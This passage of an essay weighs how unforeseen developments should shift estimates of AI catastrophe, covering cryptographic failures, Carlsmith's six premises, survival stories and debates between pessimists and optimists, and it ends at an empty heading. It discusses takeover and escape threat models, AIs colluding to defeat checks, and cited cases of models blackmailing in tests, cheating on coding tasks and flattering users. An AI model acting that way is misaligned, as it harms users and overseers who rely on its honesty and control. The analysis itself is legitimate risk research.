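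Other failures involved things the mathematical analysis didn't cover. The reference software for ML-KEM needed three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets from how long it took to run. Cryptographers don't usually count this as a design flaw, but it can still expose users' messages. If people send 2⁴⁰ messages to the same FrodoKEM key, a large-scale attack that is feasible today can decrypt one of them, which contradicts an official claim about its security. FrodoKEM's designers renamed that version and issued a replacement.

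Bernstein complains that defenders of a system often respond to a new attack by narrowing their claim to exclude every known attack, and the next attack then defeats the narrower claim. Their argument has the same weakness as ordinary paranoia, which guards only against attacks people have already thought of.

Even designs that have passed several rounds of review can fail. In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round of a separate competition for digital signatures, including HAWK, the only lattice system among them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that "significantly weakens" HAWK. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company's Mythos Preview model did most of the research, while people chose the direction and checked the results extensively. The attack affected no production systems.

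At the same time, Anthropic announced a second attack, on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It works against only seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and needs an impractical amount of data. AES has been a standard for over two decades, so designs can hold up after long testing. Pessimists would reply that the first superhuman AI won't have been through such testing.

This record is good evidence that new security designs often have flaws their makers missed, but weaker evidence about surprises in general. Bernstein was arguing against a proposal to rely on ML-KEM alone, so he had reason to focus on failures, and some of the attacks he describes remove only a small part of a system's protection. Surprises also tend to lower estimates of security partly because cryptographers measure security by how much computation the best known attack needs. A new attack can only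 lower that figure, and it rises only if someone finds a mistake in a published attack.

Bernstein's own advice shows how a plan can survive surprises. He wants to keep the older elliptic-curve encryption underneath the new layer, so that an attacker has to break both. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. These layers depend on different mathematics, whereas Amber's two locks shared a weakness. The pessimists' arithmetic therefore applies to plans in which every part is necessary, and much less to plans with independent backups.

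Some people want to control powerful AI systems by setting them against each other, as a backup of this sort. According to Arbital, these people tend to imagine the systems giving up instead of looking for ways to cooperate. If the systems did cooperate, that single surprise would remove all the checks at once.

### Builders and outside assessors

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, replied at length to Yudkowsky's 2023 interview. He thought the rocket remark confused two roles, because Yudkowsky is an outside commentator who says the rocket won't fly, not the engineer who says it will. If the engineer is wrong about something, the rocket is less likely to work, but if the commentator is wrong, it is more likely to work. By this reasoning, someone whose arguments nearly all point toward catastrophe should, on average, become more hopeful on learning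 that one of them is mistaken.

A commenter on Pope's post gave the example of someone judging in advance whether a spacecraft can be built, who has to think of solutions as well as problems. They may realize that the heat of reentry would destroy the ship but fail to think of a better heat-resistant tile, and so be too pessimistic. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had meant something narrower, that engineers rarely solve a problem by accident, without noticing it. Finding the right filament for the light bulb, for example, took decades of deliberate work. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's point, because someone could deliberately invent the tile after the assessor had dismissed the project.

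The second commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky might have meant that his view only requires AI safety to be harder than most people think, as new projects usually are. The optimists need it to be easier than people think, which is unusual. But the commenter admitted that "people" here doesn't include Yudkowsky, and that outside observers often overestimate how hard something will be.

The history of AI contains both kinds of mistake. Yudkowsky's example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which aimed for substantial progress on problems such as language from ten researchers working for two months. Those results took about 70 years. In Pope's examples, AI methods worked better than expected. Many theorists expected very large neural networks to memorize their training data and learn nothing general, but such networks now dominate the field. Yudkowsky had also assumed that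 generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI systems to produce images, couldn't have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within a day.

So Pope is right that the rocket remark gives Yudkowsky no reason to become more pessimistic. It is a warning to people who expect a plan to work because they have checked all the problems they know of. Arithmetic from the second dialogue illustrates the difference. Coral measures improvements by how much they multiply the odds of success. A fivefold improvement takes a project from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, which is still hopeless, but it raises a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

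Suppose someone gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, roughly Yudkowsky's figure, and the next surprise will either multiply or divide the odds of survival by five. A helpful surprise would raise the chance to about 21%, and a harmful one would lower it to about 1%. Conservation of expected evidence requires the probability-weighted average to stay at 5%, so this person has to expect harmful surprises to be four times as likely as helpful ones. Someone who gives survival an 85% chance would have to expect surprises of the same strength to be helpful about 73% of the time.

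In this example, a high estimate already includes the belief that most surprises will be harmful, so that belief can't raise the estimate further. It can give someone with a low estimate a reason to raise theirs, but only if the belief has independent support. The record of cryptography provides some, if AI safety is similar enough to cryptography.

### Whether AI safety is like computer security

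Pope thinks AI development is less fragile than rocketry or computer security. Developers can usually double a model's size or its training data and it still works, whereas a rocket would explode if someone doubled the size of its fuel tanks. He also says that security systems can fail after small changes. Many of them add a *salt*, a piece of random text, to each password before hashing it. The salt is nearly useless if programmers add it after hashing. A reader objected that programmers can put the salt at either end of the password without any harm, so security tolerates some changes too. These examples don't settle much, because either side can choose a change that suits its case.

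Another commenter gave a better reply, that the rocket analogy was about aiming a system, not getting it to run. A rocket with working engines will still miss the Moon if one maneuver uses twice the planned thrust, unless the rocket has good error correction. Similarly, a larger model may be more capable without being any closer to what its developers want. Pope's side answers that training does correct errors. It clearly corrects those that affect a model's training score, but the two sides disagree about how many important errors leave that score unchanged.

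Pope's other objection is that training has no attacker. If a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers will study it, and before long it will stop almost none. A training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time, by contrast, doesn't get worse with use. Users do try to trick models after release, but Pope says the models themselves aren't looking for ways to be tricked. He accepts that a bad enough failure would produce an adversary, the misaligned AI. But that future AI can't sabotage the research meant to prevent it, so he thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating hostile systems instead of trying to withstand them.

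This is a strong objection to treating every training problem as a contest with an enemy. Its force depends on whether the method works 99% of the time and whether anyone can recover from the remaining 1%. It also assumes that the model can't yet resist its training. Yudkowsky agrees with Pope that developers should avoid creating hostile systems, but he thinks this is much harder than Pope does. A plan for doing it can still have hidden assumptions even if no one is trying to exploit them.

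His position leaves some room for helpful surprises. In 2023 he said that researchers could solve alignment with 50 years and unlimited attempts, and that they would probably need a different kind of AI from today's huge neural networks. The claim in his 2025 book with Soares is limited to present methods, so a new method or an agreement not to build such systems could save people without proving the claim wrong. When Soares said in 2026 that extinction was the most likely outcome, he was also predicting that neither would probably arrive in time.

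## The optimists' view: surprises help at least as often as they harm

Optimists make two claims that people often confuse. The weaker is that surprises are symmetric, meaning that unforeseen developments are on the whole no more dangerous than those already listed (*q* equals *m* in the formula for the catch-all). The stronger is that surprises favor safety (*q* is below *m*). Symmetry is enough to answer someone who wants to raise an estimate because of the unknown, but it can't justify lowering one. It also needs evidence, because unlike the neutral view, it is a claim about what the unforeseen developments will be like.

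The reader who contrasted AI with lotteries argued for something like symmetry, since people's weak models of AI should fail in both good and bad ways. The physicist David Deutsch makes the bolder claim that an optimist expects new knowledge to bring progress, even in its unforeseeable consequences. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. That fits the first claim, but he also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which fits the second. Inferring the second of Cowen's statements from the first without further argument would be Alexander's Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

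### Disasters are easier to describe

Cowen argues that people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future from a blank slate. They can describe destruction in one word ("boom!"), but to describe survival they have to explain how everything in a changed world would fit together, which gets harder as they go on. He thinks they should pull back from such pessimistic conclusions, since nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do either.

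If he is right, people should discount the disasters on their lists. In the earlier example, the person's listed hypotheses contribute 12 percentage points, and the catch-all gets 20% of the probability. If the ease of telling disaster stories has doubled the listed figure, it should be 6 points. The total then falls from 15% to 9% if *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all, is 15%, and from 20% to 14% if *q* is 40%. The discount is 6 points either way, and it gives this person no reason to prefer one value of *q* to the other.

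Ways to cause destruction aren't always easy to describe, either. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But the bomb worked by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, and nobody could have found this plausible without knowing a good deal of recent physics. Nielsen adds that any route to extinction that people can now describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. Lists of known dangers therefore omit any that only a superintelligence could find. He admits that his belief in such dangers rests partly on intuition, and suspects that economists have less feel than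 physicists for what is still undiscovered in the physical world.

Cowen's examples are better evidence that the effects of new technology are unpredictable than that they will be good. He credits the printing press with the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also connects it with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. That is a fair reply to Cowen's agnosticism, but it helps pessimists only if their technical arguments about AI are anywhere near as reliable as reactor engineering.

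### Solutions that nobody knows yet

Deutsch's argument bears more directly on the catch-all. In *The Bright Side*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only a lack of knowledge can make it technologically impossible. Forecasters can foresee many problems but not the knowledge that will solve them. A forecast of the effects of population growth, for instance, will be too gloomy if it counts what each additional person will need to live at today's standard but leaves out what that person will discover. Deutsch calls this mistake the "Malthusian prophetic fallacy".

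Times Higher Education's review of David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* explains his distinction between prediction, which rests on present knowledge, and prophecy, which comes from being unable to imagine future knowledge. One of Deutsch's examples of prophecy is the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already found all the more important fundamental laws and expected future discoveries to lie in the sixth decimal place. Michelson left out relativity and quantum theory because he hadn't conceived of them, not because he had judged them unlikely.

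This is a real reason to expect solutions in the catch-all, but Michelson's mistake shows that it can also contain dangers. People had to understand relativity, among other things, before an atomic bomb seemed plausible. We can't foresee the weapons that future knowledge will make possible any more than the remedies, so the bias toward gloom that Deutsch describes appears only where problems are easier to foresee than solutions. That was true of population, where people could calculate future needs with arithmetic. It is less clearly true of AI, if Nielsen is right that the worst dangers are also hard to foresee.

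Deutsch illustrates his optimism with a prisoner who wins a reprieve from execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner might escape, learn a conjuring trick or persuade the king to repeal the law, and he needs only one such idea to work. Twenty independent ideas, each with a 5% chance of working, would give him a 64% chance of survival (1 − 0.95²⁰). Pessimists make the reverse calculation, in which a plan works only if all its assumptions hold.

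But all of the prisoner's ideas depend on his having the year. If there is a 50% chance that the king changes his mind on the first night, the prisoner's chance of survival falls to 32%. Deutsch allows for this when he says that people fail because they didn't know enough "in time". People can look for a cure for a disease over many generations, but they can't keep looking for a way to control AI if they are extinct, and they might not be allowed to if they are permanently under AI rule.

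One reader of a talk by Deutsch objected that forecasters who know they tend to leave out solutions can already give some probability to a "technological solution that does away with problem X", which follows from conservation of expected evidence. Deutsch would probably reject this, because he doesn't think expecting progress is a matter of probability. He says that when President Kennedy proposed going to the Moon, people could reasonably expect success, but nobody could have calculated its probability, since it depended on undiscovered solutions to unknown problems. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep working on AI safety, but it doesn't provide a value for *q*.

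Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress and is skeptical of predictions of doom, noticed a further difficulty. People have overcome famine, disease and wild animals because they are intelligent and nature isn't. The more confident someone is that intelligence can overcome any obstacle, the more they should worry about an intelligent AI, because people could then be the obstacle. Crawford answers that empires won through science, infrastructure and wealth built up over time, and that a new AI would start without these. A reader replied that the modern United States would easily defeat the whole world of the year 1200, which had about the same population. This supports Crawford's view that accumulated technology matters more than raw intelligence. But it also shows the danger of falling behind, and an AI that could read what people have written wouldn't have to accumulate everything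 from scratch.

### Success without dignity

In 2022 Yudkowsky thought survival so unlikely that he suggested people aim instead to help humanity "die with dignity". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied in 2023 that "success without dignity" was possible. Even assuming that the field of AI safety would barely grow and would produce no very surprising insights, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, which is optimistic only compared with Yudkowsky's view.

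Karnofsky imagines developers building an AI about as capable as a person. Much of its training consists of predicting text, which may give it humanlike concepts of what people want. The developers take ordinary precautions. They train some AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, test their systems hard for bad behavior, and perhaps learn to read their internal states. If this works, safe systems could outnumber unsafe ones. Copies of the safe systems could then do safety research, gather evidence that persuades governments to monitor AI projects, or patch security holes faster than attackers find them.

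He expects all this to look messy up close, as he thinks most successful human projects do, including the eradication of smallpox. But flawed protection may still work, as when a bed net with large holes keeps someone from getting malaria.

Everything in his argument is on his list of possibilities, so it doesn't depend on unforeseen solutions. By luck, he means that known uncertainties turn out well, for instance that training happens to produce the intended behavior. Someone who accepts his picture should therefore lower *m*, the average danger of the listed possibilities, but may leave *q* unchanged. His argument is still a serious reply to the claim that people can survive only through a miracle.

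Karnofsky considers three objections: that AI could quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, that even human-level ability may require ambitious and misaligned aims, and that attackers may win even if safe AIs outnumber them. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right, but the chance that at least one is right could be higher. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, that chance would be 78% (1 − 0.6³). At 20% each, it would be 49%. The objections are probably related, which would lower these figures, and one correct objection might not be enough to defeat the optimists' case.

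Soares is much more confident about the second objection. In Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares holds that, without special countermeasures, training an AI to do important scientific research would very probably make it pursue dangerous intermediate goals, such as gaining power, and would not make it willing enough to accept correction. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but much less likely, at least under some kinds of training. In 2023 Karnofsky was reassured that the most capable models had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and developers have since relied on it much more heavily.

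### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the most detailed account of how society could absorb surprises. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but to spread slowly, because organizations need time to change how they work. They also think organizations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. An organization would shut down and redesign a robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, long before putting it in charge of a factory.

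The optimists rely mostly on defenses outside the AI. Companies can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, keep backups of critical components, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. A circuit breaker can work even if nobody foresaw why the system would cross the threshold, which is a good reason to lower *q*. The deeper half of the security mindset doesn't depend on knowing what the surprise will be either.

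Narayanan and Kapoor support their optimism with the record of self-driving cars. Cautious Waymo became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media went differently. Competition pushed companies to use recommendation algorithms more, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. They also leave out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry could weaken the usual controls.

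Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes surprises in both directions. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, led to harms such as "AI psychosis" that took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor say the social effects of the next three to five years are "anyone's guess". This comes close to treating good and bad surprises as equally likely, and their optimism rests on society's ability to adapt, not on a belief that the surprises will be pleasant. Neither example was nearly as serious as an AI catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about whether adaptation would prevent one.

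The guide also says that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against that view because it happened during a test, so slow adoption by businesses offered no protection. But society survived the shock, and OpenAI later paused some of its training, which is the kind of adjustment optimists expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could establish this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting such risks aside. The asteroid example supports the objection, because 2% was a reasonable estimate until the measurements came in. Calling a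 risk speculative gives a reason to study it but doesn't lower the present estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself, and that they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. Anyone relying on their view should include that possibility in their risk estimate. Suppose someone is 80% sure the thesis is right, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it is and 30% if it isn't. The total risk is then about 7%, and 6 of those percentage points come from the possibility that the thesis is wrong.

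### Whether the case for doom can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the pessimists haven't given evidence for their view. The three have an interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complaining that its main chapter on misalignment has a long conversation between two fictional aliens and a series of stories about a fictional AI company, but practically no research on real systems.

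They also reject the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and that a trained AI's preferences will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in the network, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, for example, will probably think so too. This is a reasonable criticism of the evolution analogy, but the comparison with a child is also an analogy, and a child, unlike an AI, starts with a human brain.

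Yudkowsky and Soares cite real misbehavior, including one model that used blackmail in a test and another that cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices, and so are poor evidence for "alien drives". A commenter answers that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences could cause a disaster.

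Their larger complaint is that no evidence could count against the pessimists' theory. If an AI misbehaves, pessimists count it as evidence of bad motives, and if it is friendly, they say its makers trained it to appear so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people have long experience with coworkers and none with superintelligent AI. Pessimists can also reasonably treat misbehavior as stronger evidence than friendliness, since companies train AIs not to misbehave. But by conservation of expected evidence, if misbehavior raises their estimate of the risk, its absence must lower that estimate at least a little.

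Pessimists have made some testable predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This record supports the optimists' belief that society's response is harder to foresee than the technology, but it doesn't establish that the response will be better than expected.

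Many pessimists also predicted before 2020 that intelligent machines would pursue their goals ruthlessly, and this prediction has done worse. Some optimists now count the mostly humanlike behavior of language models as a failure of the pessimists' view. If they are right, the pessimists' theory was at least partly testable after all. Pessimists can answer that the prediction was about more capable systems, but then today's models can't do much to confirm their theory either.

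Optimists have taken similar risks with their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that evidence has already refuted these predictions or soon will. The persuasion prediction is hard to settle, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't think talking someone into giving a £20 bonus to charity is enough to refute it, since people often do that willingly. But the prediction matters a good deal to their case, because they say AI would be much easier to control if worries about superhuman persuasion turned out to be unfounded. If the prediction clearly failed, that would weaken their confidence in human oversight.

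### What helpful surprises would have to do

Even if all these criticisms of the pessimists succeeded, they would mostly lower the estimate for dangers people have already described. To lower *q* as well, an optimist has to show that unforeseen developments will include enough help to outweigh the harm. Counting helpful and harmful surprises isn't enough, because a harmful one can change the estimate by more. For someone at 15%, good news can lower the estimate by at most 15 points, while bad news can raise it by up to 85. It would take three equally likely helpful surprises, each lowering the estimate to 5%, to offset one harmful surprise that raises it to 45%, since 0.25 × 45 + 0.75 × 5 = 15.

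The help must also suit the danger and arrive in time. Slow adoption by businesses does little against a system that escapes during testing. A method that makes AI perfectly obedient would prevent it from rebelling, but as Nielsen warns, the AI would also obey a doomsday cult. A solution found after people have lost control may come too late to use.

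## How an estimate's construction decides which way its omissions push

People who know that their estimate leaves things out can sometimes tell which way it errs by looking at how they built it. Suppose someone lists three independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). If they have missed a fourth, equally likely way, that estimate is too low and should be 18.5%. Someone else lists four ways in which humanity could survive, and gives each a 50% chance of working if the previous ones have failed, so the chance of catastrophe is 6.25% (0.5⁴). If they have missed a fifth way, with a 20% chance of working if the other four fail, their estimate is too high and should be 5%.

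A third method is to list the conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls such an estimate *conjunctive*, and calls it *disjunctive* if any one of several conditions would be enough. A conjunctive estimate can err either way:

| What the estimate lists | What it leaves out | Resulting estimate of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ways to fail | Another way to fail | Too low |
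| Ways to survive | Another way to survive | Too high |
| Conditions for catastrophe | Another route that doesn't need them all | Too low |
| Conditions for catastrophe | Another condition | Too high |

The table assumes that the probabilities of the listed items are right, but an unforeseen development can change those probabilities too. Suppose the person with three ways to fail has missed a fourth, and has also missed a defense with a 40% chance of blocking all four. Their answer should then be 11.1%, lower than the 14.3% they started with. A list of dangers is therefore sure to underestimate the risk only if everything it omits is another danger.

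### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5% is conjunctive. He explains it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some powerful skill such as hacking or scientific research, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He lists six things that could happen by 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

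| Premise | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
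| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as the wrong people gaining too much power through AI.

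But he also has doubts that would lower the estimate. The whole picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such pictures are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The fifth premise may also depend on unstated conditions. To get from causing a trillion dollars of damage to controlling the world, the systems might need to obtain huge amounts of computing power and hide from people who are looking for them. If 40% doesn't allow enough for these obstacles, the total is too high.

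The premises he listed affect his estimate more than the omissions he identified. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, a much bigger change than the percentage point or two he had allowed for missing routes.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure much too low. Carlsmith had written a shorter version with three premises, which again came to about 5%. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) gives those three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%.

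Soares also objected to the method, arguing that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities and so tend to put each step near 50%. Three such steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He then tried the six-premise version himself and got 69%, 8 points lower than with three premises, which he took as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

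Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. Arbital's article of that name illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

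Arbital criticizes Silver's estimates for the later stages, though it doesn't claim that 2% was necessarily a bad estimate in 2015. If Trump had already won the first four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should have been far above 50%. Forecasters know to make this adjustment, but they find it hard to adjust enough for something they have only imagined. They may also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the contested convention Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

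Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If he is right, Carlsmith's fifth premise should be close to certain once the fourth is true. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a higher figure. Raising the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would double his total estimate to about 10%, without adding any new route to catastrophe.

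Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method, and his worst example of it was a blog post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman, who wrote the post, defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and he had hoped that cryonics would turn out to be worth paying for. But he admits that his first version went wrong because it had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Small catch-alls added to every stage of a long chain can therefore add up to a very large one.

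Kaufman's evidence for the method is that companies use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing the overall rate. But companies can measure how many people complete each step and correct their figures, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises. Yudkowsky's case against the method rests on two examples, one of which Kaufman disputes. As Carlsmith points out, a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Someone who skips the steps and guesses 77% may also have overlooked conditions they would have considered if they had made a list.

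### Turning the argument around

Carlsmith tried to check for bias by rewording his premises as reasons for hope, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replied that this only restated the calculation, because catastrophe still required six things to go wrong and any one of them going right was enough for survival. He thought a real check would list what survival requires. For example, he supposed humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

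Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. People might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, for instance. Soares's chain leaves out such routes to survival, just as Carlsmith's leaves out routes to catastrophe. If there is a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions fails, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46% (22.5 + 0.3 × 77.5).

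Logic alone can't determine which chain to use, since "all six must go wrong" and "one going right is enough" describe the same situation. Carlsmith thinks some claims do have many independent parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying small probabilities is the right response to such a claim. Other claims have parts that look independent but share a common cause. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares says that most possible outcomes are disastrous and that only a narrow path leads to survival. He needs evidence about AI to support that claim, because the way he arranges his premises can't support it.

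Carlsmith and Soares also use the catch-all differently in this exchange. Carlsmith, the more hopeful of the two, said that "things we can't think of right now" are plausibly the largest category of ways for an AI to gain overwhelming power. Soares, the more pessimistic, said that most of his hope lies in some surprise he hasn't thought of. This is consistent with his pessimism, because someone who has rejected nearly every way to survive that they know of has little left to hope for except the unknown.

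### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their estimate from ways to survive. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct or loses the ability to make meaningful choices, but not if AI merely gains political control, and they look ahead a few thousand years. They describe four survival stories:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
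- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of doing so.

Each story gets a probability on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. At 50% each, the chance of destruction is 6.25%, as in the earlier example. At 10% each, the chance of destruction is 66%, and at 90% each, it is one in 10,000. Someone unsure whether each story has a 5% or a 25% chance should get a range from 32% to 81%, although the paper gives the lower end as 24%.

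Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. They mention that one could add "other survival stories", but leave this to the reader and see no obvious reason why it would justify strong optimism. Adding a story could still bring an estimate below 5%. For a person who gives each listed story a 50% chance of working, the unlisted story would need more than a 20% chance. For the person whose overall risk estimate is 66%, it would need about a 92% chance.

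The paper mentions some unusual ways to survive, including people merging with machines and several hostile AIs holding one another in check. It treats these as special cases of the last two stories. This keeps the list at four, but someone who gives oversight a 50% chance may not have had a standoff between hostile AIs in mind.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even a person with no information should put the chance of destruction above 6.25%. He expects the best way to oversee powerful AI will be with other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and assigns each 25%, half of the original 50%. If alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so oversight has a 75% chance of failing. The chance of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%.

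Grossi's multiplication is right, but he calls a 50% increase a 33% increase. His assumptions also conflict. He supposes that aligned AI always provides successful oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance, AI-based oversight must have at least a 50% chance too, not the 25% he gives it. That would account for the entire 50% he allows for oversight, so oversight would have no chance of succeeding if alignment failed, and the chance of destruction would be 12.5%.

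Cappelen and colleagues can also reply that their 50% is the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, so anyone who took that condition seriously has already excluded methods that need aligned AI. Grossi's example is a good warning to people who overlooked the condition. Overlooking it is the same mistake that Arbital attributes to Silver, but here it makes catastrophe look less likely.

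Survival stories can also fail together because of a common cause, however they are divided. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and AI companies will be competent. If they are, each of the four stories has an 80% chance of working, and if they aren't, each has a 20% chance. Each story still has a 50% chance overall, but all four fail 20.6% of the time. Someone who missed the common cause and multiplied four 50% chances would get 6.25%, less than a third of the right answer. A list of survival stories can therefore make catastrophe look too unlikely even when it leaves out some ways to survive.

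Grossi doubts that anyone can put a number on the stories nobody has listed. Counting them as one story with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25% estimate to 3.125%, while counting them as four stories with a 50% chance each lowers it to 0.39%. This sensitivity is a common problem with the principle of indifference, but it doesn't rule out using evidence to narrow the estimate.

### Missing branches

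People also tend to underestimate how much a list leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Participants were shown a tree for a car that won't start and estimated how often each branch would be the cause, including a final branch for all other problems. Those who saw the full tree gave about 8% to that last branch.

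For another group, the researchers removed three branches, including the starting and ignition systems. The first group had given those three branches a total of about 39%, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two parts more total weight than the single branch.

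The experiment tested only causes of failure, but its explanation probably applies to safeguards as well. People judge a list mainly by the items on it, and they are no better placed to notice a missing way to survive than a missing way to fail. Forecasters who list dangers would then tend to give too little probability to unlisted dangers, and those who list safeguards would do the same with unlisted safeguards. Adding an "other" entry doesn't solve the problem, because the participants had one and still gave it too little. The effect of splitting also suggests that an optimist could make survival look more likely by dividing alignment into several techniques, and a pessimist could do the same for catastrophe by dividing up the dangers.

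The researchers knew what they had removed from the car's tree, but nobody has a full tree for AI, so forecasters can't use the experiment to work out how much is missing. The experiment also doesn't help people who never used a list. Many survey respondents may simply pick a number that feels right, and readers can't tell from such a number whether it leaves out more dangers or more safeguards.

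### When the argument itself may be wrong

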